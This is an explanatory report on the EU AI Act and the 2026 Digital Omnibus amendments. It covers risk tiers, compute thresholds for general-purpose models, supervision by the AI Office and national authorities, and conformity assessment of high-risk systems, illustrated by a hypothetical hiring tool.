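# The EU's AI rules on risk tiers, audits and transparency, and their use as a model for other jurisdictions

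## What are the EU's AI rules, and whom do they bind?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies and public bodies in all 27 member states, along with many outside the EU. The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, subjects sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring to checks before sale, requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves most other software alone. Separate duties apply to the large models on which many AI products run. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha observed in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most governments at the time were issuing ethics guidelines and recommendations. The EU chose binding rules, which is one reason legislators elsewhere treat the Act as a possible model.

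In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act by adopting the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The Omnibus postponed most duties for high-risk systems, added two bans and gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, a larger role in supervision. Many older descriptions of the Act are therefore wrong about what applies today.

### Product-safety law, adapted

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) ties its rules for high-risk AI to the New Legislative Framework, the system under which products such as toys, lifts and medical devices reach the EU market. Recital 9, one of the numbered explanations at the head of the Act, makes this link. Under the framework, legislation sets general safety requirements and technical standards fill in the detail. The manufacturer checks the product against them, sometimes with an outside testing body, and attaches the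 CE mark. National inspectors can later order an unsafe product off the market. The Act also takes much of its vocabulary from the framework, including "conformity assessment", "importer", "distributor", "withdrawal" and "recall".

AI fits this mould imperfectly. A lift has one purpose, and an engineer can test it for that purpose. The Act applies the same idea to AI systems, defining a system's "intended purpose" as whatever use the provider states in its instructions and marketing. A large language model has no single purpose, so the Act has a separate chapter for such models. Legislators also extended the list of harms beyond health and safety to cover violations of fundamental rights, which are harder to test for. Unfair treatment of job applicants, for example, is harder to measure than the strength of a lift cable.

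The Act's main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns the internal market. Member states therefore may not add their own restrictions on developing, selling or using AI systems unless the Act allows it. For example, they may keep or introduce rules that protect workers better than the Act does.

### The basic definitions

Article 3 contains the definitions, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces them with every change marked. For example, suppose a software firm in Lyon sells a supermarket chain a program that ranks job applications.

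An **AI system** is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. The Lyon program is an AI system if it learned from past applications which candidates to favour. Recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written by people, such as a program that applies a manager's rule to reject everyone without a driving licence.

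A **general-purpose AI model** can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. One example is the language model underneath ChatGPT, while ChatGPT itself, with its interface and filters, is an AI system built on that model. If the Lyon firm builds its program on another company's language model, that company must meet the duties for models and the Lyon firm must meet those for systems.

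The **provider** is whoever develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for a fee or for free. Here the provider is the Lyon firm. If the supermarket had commissioned the program and started using it under its own brand, the supermarket would be the provider.

The **deployer** is the organisation or person using the system under its own authority, in this case the supermarket. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan their own holiday is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

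**Placing on the market** means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The Lyon program is placed on the market when it is first supplied to an EU customer. Most provider duties depend on this event. A parallel term, "putting into service", applies when a maker supplies a system directly to a deployer for first use or starts using it itself.

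### Reach outside the EU

Under Article 2, whether the Act applies depends less on where a company is based than on where its product or the product's results end up. The Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A company in Texas that sells an applicant-ranking program to a Dutch employer has the same provider duties as a firm in Lyon.

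The Act can also apply to companies that sell no AI in the EU. It covers providers and deployers in other countries when people use the output of their system in the Union. Suppose a Spanish employer sends its applications to a recruitment agency in Morocco, which runs them through an AI program on its own servers and sends back a shortlist. Because the employer uses the shortlist in Spain, the agency is a deployer under the Act and the program's maker is a provider, even though the program was never on the EU market. Without this rule, an EU employer could escape the Act by outsourcing the work abroad. The rule's exact scope is less certain. Article 2 refers to output that "is used" in the Union, while recital 22 refers to output *intended* for use there. That difference could determine whether the Act covers a foreign company whose customer forwards an AI-generated document to Berlin.

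The output rule applies only to AI systems. The duties for general-purpose models apply only when a developer places its model on the EU market, so a foreign developer that has never supplied its model there, alone or inside a product, has none of these duties.

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to those built solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Free and open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk or are covered by the bans or the disclosure rules.

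### Who enforces the rules

Each member state has one or more market surveillance authorities, which supervise most AI systems. These are the same type of body that polices unsafe products such as toasters. Only the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office has no separate legal existence, and the Act's references to it are references to the Commission.

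Under the Omnibus, the AI Office now has sole charge of an AI system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, and of AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. A national authority supervises a legal assistant that a start-up builds on OpenAI's model. National authorities also supervise an insurer that only uses ChatGPT, because the AI Office's sole competence covers deployers only when they are also the provider or part of its group.

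The rule on a company's own model and system has exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, AI for the administration of justice, and certain systems from police forces, border agencies and financial institutions. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

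This arrangement spares the largest AI companies from dealing with 27 supervisors, but it concentrates the work in one office. In the Omnibus's recitals, the European Union called on the Commission to give the AI Office enough money and permanent technical staff. The same sentence guarantees no particular sum because it leaves the EU's budget procedure unchanged.

Two further bodies give advice but cannot impose penalties. The Scientific Panel, made up of 60 independent experts, supports the AI Office, mainly on general-purpose models, and can alert it to a model that may pose a risk across the EU. National authorities can also call on the experts, but may have to pay a fee. The Advisory Forum, whose members come from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia, advises the Commission and the AI Board, the committee of member states' representatives.

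### Which texts are binding

The texts that companies and journalists often group together as "the EU rules" differ considerably in legal force.

The Act is a regulation, so it binds companies and authorities directly in every member state, without any national law to carry it out. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority over its interpretation.

Commission guidelines set out how the Commission interprets the Act. They do not bind companies, and the Court can reject the Commission's interpretation. They still matter because they show how a likely opponent would argue against a company that departs from them. Member states must also take them into account when they write their rules on penalties.

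Harmonised standards are technical documents from the European standardisation organisations that describe, for example, how to manage risk in a high-risk system. Following them is voluntary, but once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must assume the provider meets the corresponding requirement until someone shows otherwise.

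The Code of Practice of July 2025 serves a similar purpose for general-purpose models but gives less legal protection. The Omnibus states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and confer no presumption of conformity. A signatory gets an accepted way to show that it complies, provided the Commission has assessed the code as adequate. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties under the Act and must demonstrate compliance by other means.

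### Why the dates moved

The EU gave two reasons for postponing the rules on high-risk systems from the original date of 2 August 2026. The harmonised standards that providers were counting on were late, and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. Keeping the original date would have required companies to prove compliance before anyone had settled how to do so. According to the law firm Cooley, both industry and member states had complained about the pace.

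The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators split off the AI part and passed it quickly so that it would take effect before the old deadline. The package's amendments to data protection and cybersecurity law were still under negotiation when the AI part passed. The AI part entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) recounts that the Commission had wanted to tie the new start to the availability of standards, while Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, preferred fixed dates. The high-risk duties will therefore begin on schedule even if the standards are late again.

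The timetable below follows the Official Journal text of the Omnibus. Dates the Omnibus did not change come from the consolidated articles in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Date | What applies from then | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, scope, the original bans, and the duty to promote AI literacy among staff | Date unchanged; literacy duty softened |
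| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; rules on notified bodies, governance and national penalties | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date, including disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes and the Commission's power to fine model providers | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Bans are new; marking had been due on 2 August 2026 |
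| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Moved from 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | Unchanged |

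Model providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could impose penalties only from August 2026, according to Stieffatre's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

In the official text, the 2 August 2030 date in the last row of the table comes from Article 111(2), which covers systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), likewise does not mark the date as a postponement. On this reading, a provider that launches a new benefits-assessment system for a ministry in 2028 gets no extra time. Cooley, by contrast, presents the date as an extended deadline for high-risk systems for public authorities in general.

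The 16-month postponement also increases the number of systems exempt under Article 111(2). A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and if one unit was sold in time, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. If the Lyon firm launches its program in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. How much this matters depends on which software updates authorities count as significant design changes, since few AI products keep the same design for long.

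### What the Omnibus tightened

The Omnibus adds two bans that apply from 2 December 2026. The first covers AI that generates or alters realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Its main target was apps that "undress" people in photographs. The second covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material.

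Each ban covers providers whose systems are built to produce such material. It also covers providers whose systems lack reasonable safeguards and so produce it foreseeably and reproducibly, without significant technical modification. An ordinary image generator with weak filters could fall into the second group, so the ban in effect partly requires providers to install safeguards. Deployers break the law only if they use a system in order to make such material. Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt.

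Parliament and the Council also rejected the Commission's proposal to drop a registration requirement for some providers. These providers work in a high-risk field but conclude that their own system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. They must still register such systems in the EU's database, on a shorter form, so authorities have a record of who has claimed exemption from the high-risk rules.

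## How do the risk tiers decide what a system or model owes?

The AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by their use, so a simple program that filters job applicants can be subject to far more requirements than a sophisticated one that recommends films. It classifies general-purpose models separately, by their capabilities, with the amount of computation used in training as a rough indicator. A company that sells both a model and a product built on it has to classify each.

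### Banned practices

Article 5 bans AI that manipulates people into seriously harmful decisions or exploits their age, disability or poverty. It bans social scoring and predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. It also bans scraping photographs to build facial-recognition databases, inferring emotions at work or in schools, deducing traits such as race or religion from biometric data, and live facial recognition by police in public places. Several of these have exceptions. For example, police may use live facial recognition to search for a kidnapping victim. The Omnibus added two bans on sexual material, bringing the total to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments.

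Testing and paperwork cannot make a banned practice lawful. Some bans depend more on the setting than on the technology. A supermarket may not use cameras to read its cashiers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. If it uses the same cameras to read its customers' emotions, the system is legal but high-risk.

### High-risk systems

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because it is used in a sensitive field, according to the European Commission's *Article 6* page.

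The product test covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. The product must also need a conformity assessment (a check before sale) by an outside body. The Omnibus narrowed this test, so software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger would be in the high-risk class, but software that predicts where the lift will be called next normally would not. The European Union also took machinery out of most of the Act's high-risk rules, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

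The use test relies on Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. For instance, a bank's credit-scoring system is high-risk, but its system for detecting financial fraud is not. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses without a new law.

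Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a report.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless someone properly reviews it.
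- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the documents.

A system never qualifies for the exemption if it profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate traits such as their reliability or performance at work. Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies. They must write down their reasoning before the system goes on sale, show it to the authorities on request, and register the system on the shorter form.

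The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples of what is and is not high-risk. It released a draft on 19 May and, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy, promised a final version by the end of the year.

### Disclosure duties and everything else

Article 50 requires disclosure for chatbots, deepfakes and some other systems, whether or not they are high-risk. A high-risk chatbot that interviews job applicants must therefore meet the high-risk requirements and also make clear that it is an AI. The Act is often depicted as a pyramid with each system on one level, which doesn't show this overlap.

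The Act sets no specific requirements for most other software, such as spam filters and programs that forecast a warehouse's stock. Providers and professional users of this software must still take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, and data protection and consumer rights laws also apply.

### Two levels for models

Every provider of a general-purpose model has basic duties, mainly to document the model and respect copyright. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10^23 training operations as an indication that a model belongs in this class. Slimmed-down versions of a large model also count, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025).

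The upper level is for general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose providers must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, lists two ways a model can enter this level. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training takes more than 10^25 operations. The second is for the Commission to designate the model as having equivalent capabilities or impact. A model trained with less compute can still qualify, because the threshold only creates a presumption.

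A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Under *Article 52*, on the same Commission site, the provider may argue when it notifies that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model keeps its status. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

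Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the best models improve, which happens every few months, but the compute threshold has stayed the same since 2024. A model that only just passed 10^25 operations in 2024 is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities, even though it may now be far behind the most advanced models. If it is, its provider would have a reasonable case for an exemption.

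### Three cases

The Lyon firm's program, which ranks job applications for a supermarket, is an AI system because it learned from past applications. It is high-risk because Annex III lists tools that filter applications and evaluate candidates. The exemption for preparatory work does not apply, even if a recruiter makes the final choice, because ranking people by how well they are likely to do a job is profiling. If the program only copied names, dates and qualifications from CVs into a standard form, it would probably qualify for the exemption, though the firm would have to document and register it.

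The supermarket also has a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries and refunds. It does nothing on the banned list, it is not a safety component, and customer service is not an Annex III use. Its provider must make sure that customers know they are dealing with an AI, a duty that Cooley lists among those the Omnibus did not postpone. But a bank's chatbot would be high-risk if it assessed whether customers could repay a loan.

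Suppose that both products run on the same frontier model. The model is not "high-risk", because that class applies only to systems. Its developer has the duties for general-purpose models and, if training took more than 10^25 operations, normally those for systemic-risk models as well. These duties are the same whether customers use the model to sort CVs or to answer questions about refunds.

The CV tool does add one obligation. Under Article 25 as amended, the Lyon firm and the model's developer must agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply with the high-risk rules. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine.

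### Calculating training compute

A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. Engineers estimate the total for training a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about six operations per parameter, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

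For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24. The table adds two larger models and compares all three with the EU's threshold and California's higher one.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
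| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

With 15 trillion tokens, a model crosses the EU line at about 111 billion parameters and the California line at about 1.1 trillion.

The formula covers only the main training run. Under Recital 111, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data also count. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model had its own 400-billion-parameter model write five trillion of the training tokens, this would add 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 operations, because generating text takes only two operations per parameter per token. The total would be 1.03 × 10^25, just above the EU line.

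### Is compute a good measure of risk?

The main advantage of using compute is that a regulator can learn about a model before anyone can test it. Developers must reserve large numbers of chips before they start training, so they can calculate the total in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Act's recitals rely on this to explain why providers should know, before a model is finished, that it will cross the threshold.

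Tests of capability come later and are becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, write in their November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The main weakness of the computation threshold is that developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same computation. Pinsent Masons raised this problem in connection with the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold, yet V3 competed with the leading models of its time.

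Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quoted the further statement that many used "considerably less" and noted that the figure includes training after the main run. The figure is therefore broadly comparable with the total the EU counts. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers "most" models and that the largest ones could still be above 10^26.

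This is a serious problem for laws that use 10^26 as their only threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, and New York's RAISE Act both use that figure. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that such a threshold can miss capable models, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also said that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended the EU's figure, 10^25, for large developers.

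McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals. The added burden may be modest, though, since the EU already applies the 10^25 presumption to models that Anthropic sells in Europe.

Kaplan's disclosure undermines the EU's threshold much less. A model trained with "under 10^26" operations could have used 5 × 10^25, which is still five times the EU threshold. But if the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 9 × 10^24 in two years, and the presumption would no longer apply.

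Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms can be a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers build a dangerous model with less computation, but cheaper hardware can be a reason to raise it, because it lets many ordinary companies cross the existing threshold. The Omnibus did not change the figure.

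Regulators would also have trouble spotting a company that exceeded the compute threshold without notifying them, because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much Anthropic used.

The Act's alternative is designation under Annex XIII, which lists what the Commission must consider. In the artificialintelligenceact.eu copy of the annex, the list begins with the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the compute. These measure what went into the model, so designation isn't based only on capability. Later criteria are more direct and include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

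Designation could cover an efficient model like DeepSeek's that stays below the compute threshold, but it is less predictable. The annex does not weight its criteria or set passing scores, so a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model will be designated. The Commission also needs enough evidence about the model to justify its decision. Using compute as a first filter and designation for the exceptions is sensible if the AI Office has the staff to look for them.

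AI companies are also considering other measures. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base shared limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a newly trained model predicts text. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But a legal threshold based on loss alone would miss the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

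### Classifying by use or by capability

Classifying systems by use works well when the harm comes from the use. A small model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a large one, even though it would fall below any compute threshold. Classifying by use also leaves harmless uses of powerful technology alone.

The risk tiers work poorly for agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own with tools such as a web browser or a company's email. The same agent could book a trip, repair a database and rank 200 CVs, and its provider cannot foresee every task. Annex III also omits some dangerous tasks. For example, it does not list programming, though an agent that writes code on a company's servers could delete data or break into another system.

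The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address part of this problem by proposing to treat a system as high-risk if its provider markets it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise. Providers of general assistants would have to accept the high-risk duties or exclude hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses in all their materials.

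Most providers of general assistants will presumably exclude high-risk uses, which moves the burden to customers. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. If a supermarket manager asks an assistant to rank CVs even though its provider has excluded that use, the supermarket might become responsible for the conformity assessment of a system it did not build. The assistant's provider would not have to hand over its documentation, because Article 25 exempts providers who clearly specified that their system must not become high-risk. Whether typing a request into an assistant counts as changing its purpose is unsettled, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article.

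Defenders of the Act can reply that the rules for models exist for this reason. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no separate duties for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributes the split between the two levels to the need for stricter controls on models with systemic risk. If a model is good at hacking, its developer must assess that danger regardless of how customers plan to use the model.

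The reply is convincing for dangers that a developer can find in the model itself, but weaker when another company creates the danger by connecting the model to tools. Annex XIII covers autonomy and tools, but only as criteria for classifying the model. A start-up that gives a model control of a retailer's purchasing and payments is the provider of an ordinary AI system, because purchasing is not an Annex III use. The Act does not require the start-up to test what its agent might do with that access. The Omnibus did not create a class for agents either, though it mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the technologies a testing body is qualified to assess.

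## Who checks a high-risk system, and do required audits work?

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must show that it meets the AI Act's requirements. For most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, the provider does this check itself, and nobody outside the company has to look at the result. Independent bodies examine the AI in many regulated products and in some biometric systems. Legally required audits of the largest online platforms in the EU and of hiring software in New York City already provide some evidence of what outside checks achieve.

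### What the provider has to show

Articles 9 to 15, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, contain the requirements for the system itself:

- Risk management (Article 9): the provider identifies foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and reduces them until the remaining risk is acceptable.
- Data (Article 10): the data for training and testing must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must look for biases in it.
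- Technical documentation (Article 11): a file must show how the system meets the requirements.
- Logs (Article 12): the system must be able to record events automatically.
- Instructions (Article 13): the deployer must learn how accurate the system is and what could make it less so.
- Human oversight (Article 14): the people in charge must be able to understand, override and stop the system.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15): the system must perform consistently and resist errors and attacks.

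Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring its products, with responsibilities clearly divided among managers and staff.

These articles contain almost no numbers. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, but the provider chooses them. Suppose the Lyon firm counts its hiring program as fair if women reach the shortlist at 80% or more of the men's rate, while a competitor requires 95%. The Act doesn't specify which figure is right. A lot therefore depends on who checks the system and which technical standards they use.

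### Internal control and notified bodies

Article 43 assigns a procedure to each type of system. The table combines the European Commission's *Article 43* page with the changes the Omnibus made for products.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and all other Annex III uses except biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
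| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider applies only part of them | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own safety law names, with the AI requirements added |

For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisor takes the place of the notified body.

*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out three steps for the provider's own assessment, called internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that its design process and its planned monitoring after sale match the documentation. The annex does not bar the engineers who built the system from carrying out all three steps.

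Assessment by a notified body is much more demanding. Take a system that reads shoppers' emotions from camera images, which counts as biometrics. If its provider cannot rely on harmonised standards, the European Commission's *Annex VII* page prescribes this sequence:

1. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another.
2. The body assesses the quality management system.
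3. The body examines the technical documentation. Where its task requires it, it gets full access to the data used for training and testing.
4. The body can demand more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it runs its own.
5. If every other reasonable method has failed, the body can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters.
6. The body issues a certificate or refuses with detailed reasons. A provider whose training data fell short must retrain the system before it applies again.
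7. After approval, the body audits the provider periodically and can retest the system.

A certificate lasts up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for AI in products, and the provider can have it renewed after a reassessment. Notified bodies must tell one another about refusals, which makes it harder for a rejected provider to get a certificate from a more lenient body.

For products, the procedure depends on older safety laws. Staff at Germany's national accreditation body, which vets testing and certification organisations, mapped these laws in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026). They found that many of the procedures differ fundamentally from Annex VII. Several include no audit of the manufacturer's quality management, so an outside body might approve a product without examining how the company develops and monitors its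 AI.

The Omnibus largely fixes this problem. Article 43 now requires a quality management assessment for AI in products too, and extends Annex VII's periodic audits to these systems. This matters because companies often update AI products after sale, and testing one version provides little evidence of how well a company will manage the next.

Another gap that Jacobs and colleagues identified is still open. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product's own safety law requires an outside assessment, and lawmakers may have set that law's risk classes without considering AI. For example, custom-made medical software that informs treatment decisions belongs in the highest class of medical device if an error could kill the patient. But EU law exempts custom-made devices from outside assessment unless they are high-class implants, so the software falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules.

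A notified body does not always have to check a high-risk system. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Manufacturers keep that option when they add high-risk AI, as long as they also apply standards that cover all the AI requirements.

### One hiring tool, from documentation to CE mark

The Lyon firm has to start complying long before it has a product to sell. *Data Protection Report*, a legal blog, notes that the high-risk duties apply during development and are harder to meet once a product is finished. It adds that companies in fields such as HR technology may never have dealt with product-safety law.

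The firm first writes down what the program is for, which is ranking applicants for supermarket jobs, and what could go wrong. The program might mark down people who took time off to raise children. A busy recruiter might accept every ranking without reading the applications.

Next the firm examines its training data. If past managers favoured men, a program that learns from their decisions will probably favour men too. To test for ethnic bias, the firm may need data on applicants' ethnicity. The Act allows using such data only if it is strictly necessary and no other data, such as synthetic data, would work. The firm must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

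The firm then tests the program against the thresholds it has chosen and records the results in the technical documentation. As a small company, it can use a simplified form, which the Commission has to provide.

After the three steps of internal control, the firm signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for compliance. It adds a digital CE mark to the program's interface and registers the program in the EU's database. It can then sell the program without any authority's approval. The CE mark on a hiring tool, for example, means the provider has declared that the tool complies. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark.

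The supermarket receives the program with instructions that state its accuracy and known limits. As a private retailer, it does not have to assess the program's impact on fundamental rights before using it. That duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

The Lyon firm must keep collecting information on how the program performs. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months and the documentation for ten years. If the firm has reason to think the program breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the program. A version that also scored video interviews would probably need a new conformity assessment. If the program keeps learning after sale, changes that the firm planned and documented in the original assessment do not require a new one.

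A national authority can ask to see the documentation and logs if it gives reasons. It may never ask, and if it does, it may be the first outside the company to read them.

### Standards, and why they are late

Harmonised standards are supposed to replace phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" with methods engineers can follow. The Commission asks the European standardisation organisations to write these standards. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, run a joint AI committee, JTC 21, where experts from across Europe draft the texts. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each published standard against the Act before citing it in the Official Journal, which triggers the presumption of conformity.

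A provider that follows a standard is presumed to comply only with the requirements that standard covers. If the standard covers data quality, for example, the provider still has to show in some other way that people can oversee its system.

Work on the standards is well behind schedule. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. At the committee's meeting in Copenhagen the following month, the Commission again pressed for the "long-overdue" texts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

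The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026 and covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer way to show compliance with Article 17. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal in October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

EN 18286 will help companies organise their work, but it is a standard for the organisation, not the product. A company could follow the standard's procedures and still sell a program that ranks women unfairly. Other standards in the series deal more directly with the system, on subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

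The legal effect of EN 18286 is also slightly unclear. Article 40 grants the presumption of conformity for the system requirements in Articles 8 to 15, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. Wording that the Omnibus added elsewhere in Article 40 refers to a presumption for both. By citing the standard, the Commission seems to have adopted the broader reading, but a provider in a dispute would have to rely on inconsistent wording.

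The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if standards remain delayed or don't adequately address fundamental rights. Systems that follow these specifications get the same presumption of conformity. This safeguard is useful because standards committees are better equipped to decide how to measure a difference in how a system treats men and women than how large a difference the law should tolerate.

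### Are there enough notified bodies?

Late standards affect hiring tools and biometric systems differently. The Lyon firm can assess its own program even without standards, though it will be less sure of the result. The provider of an emotion-reading camera system must use a notified body if there are no standards or common specifications to apply. These delays therefore create more work for notified bodies, which are also running late.

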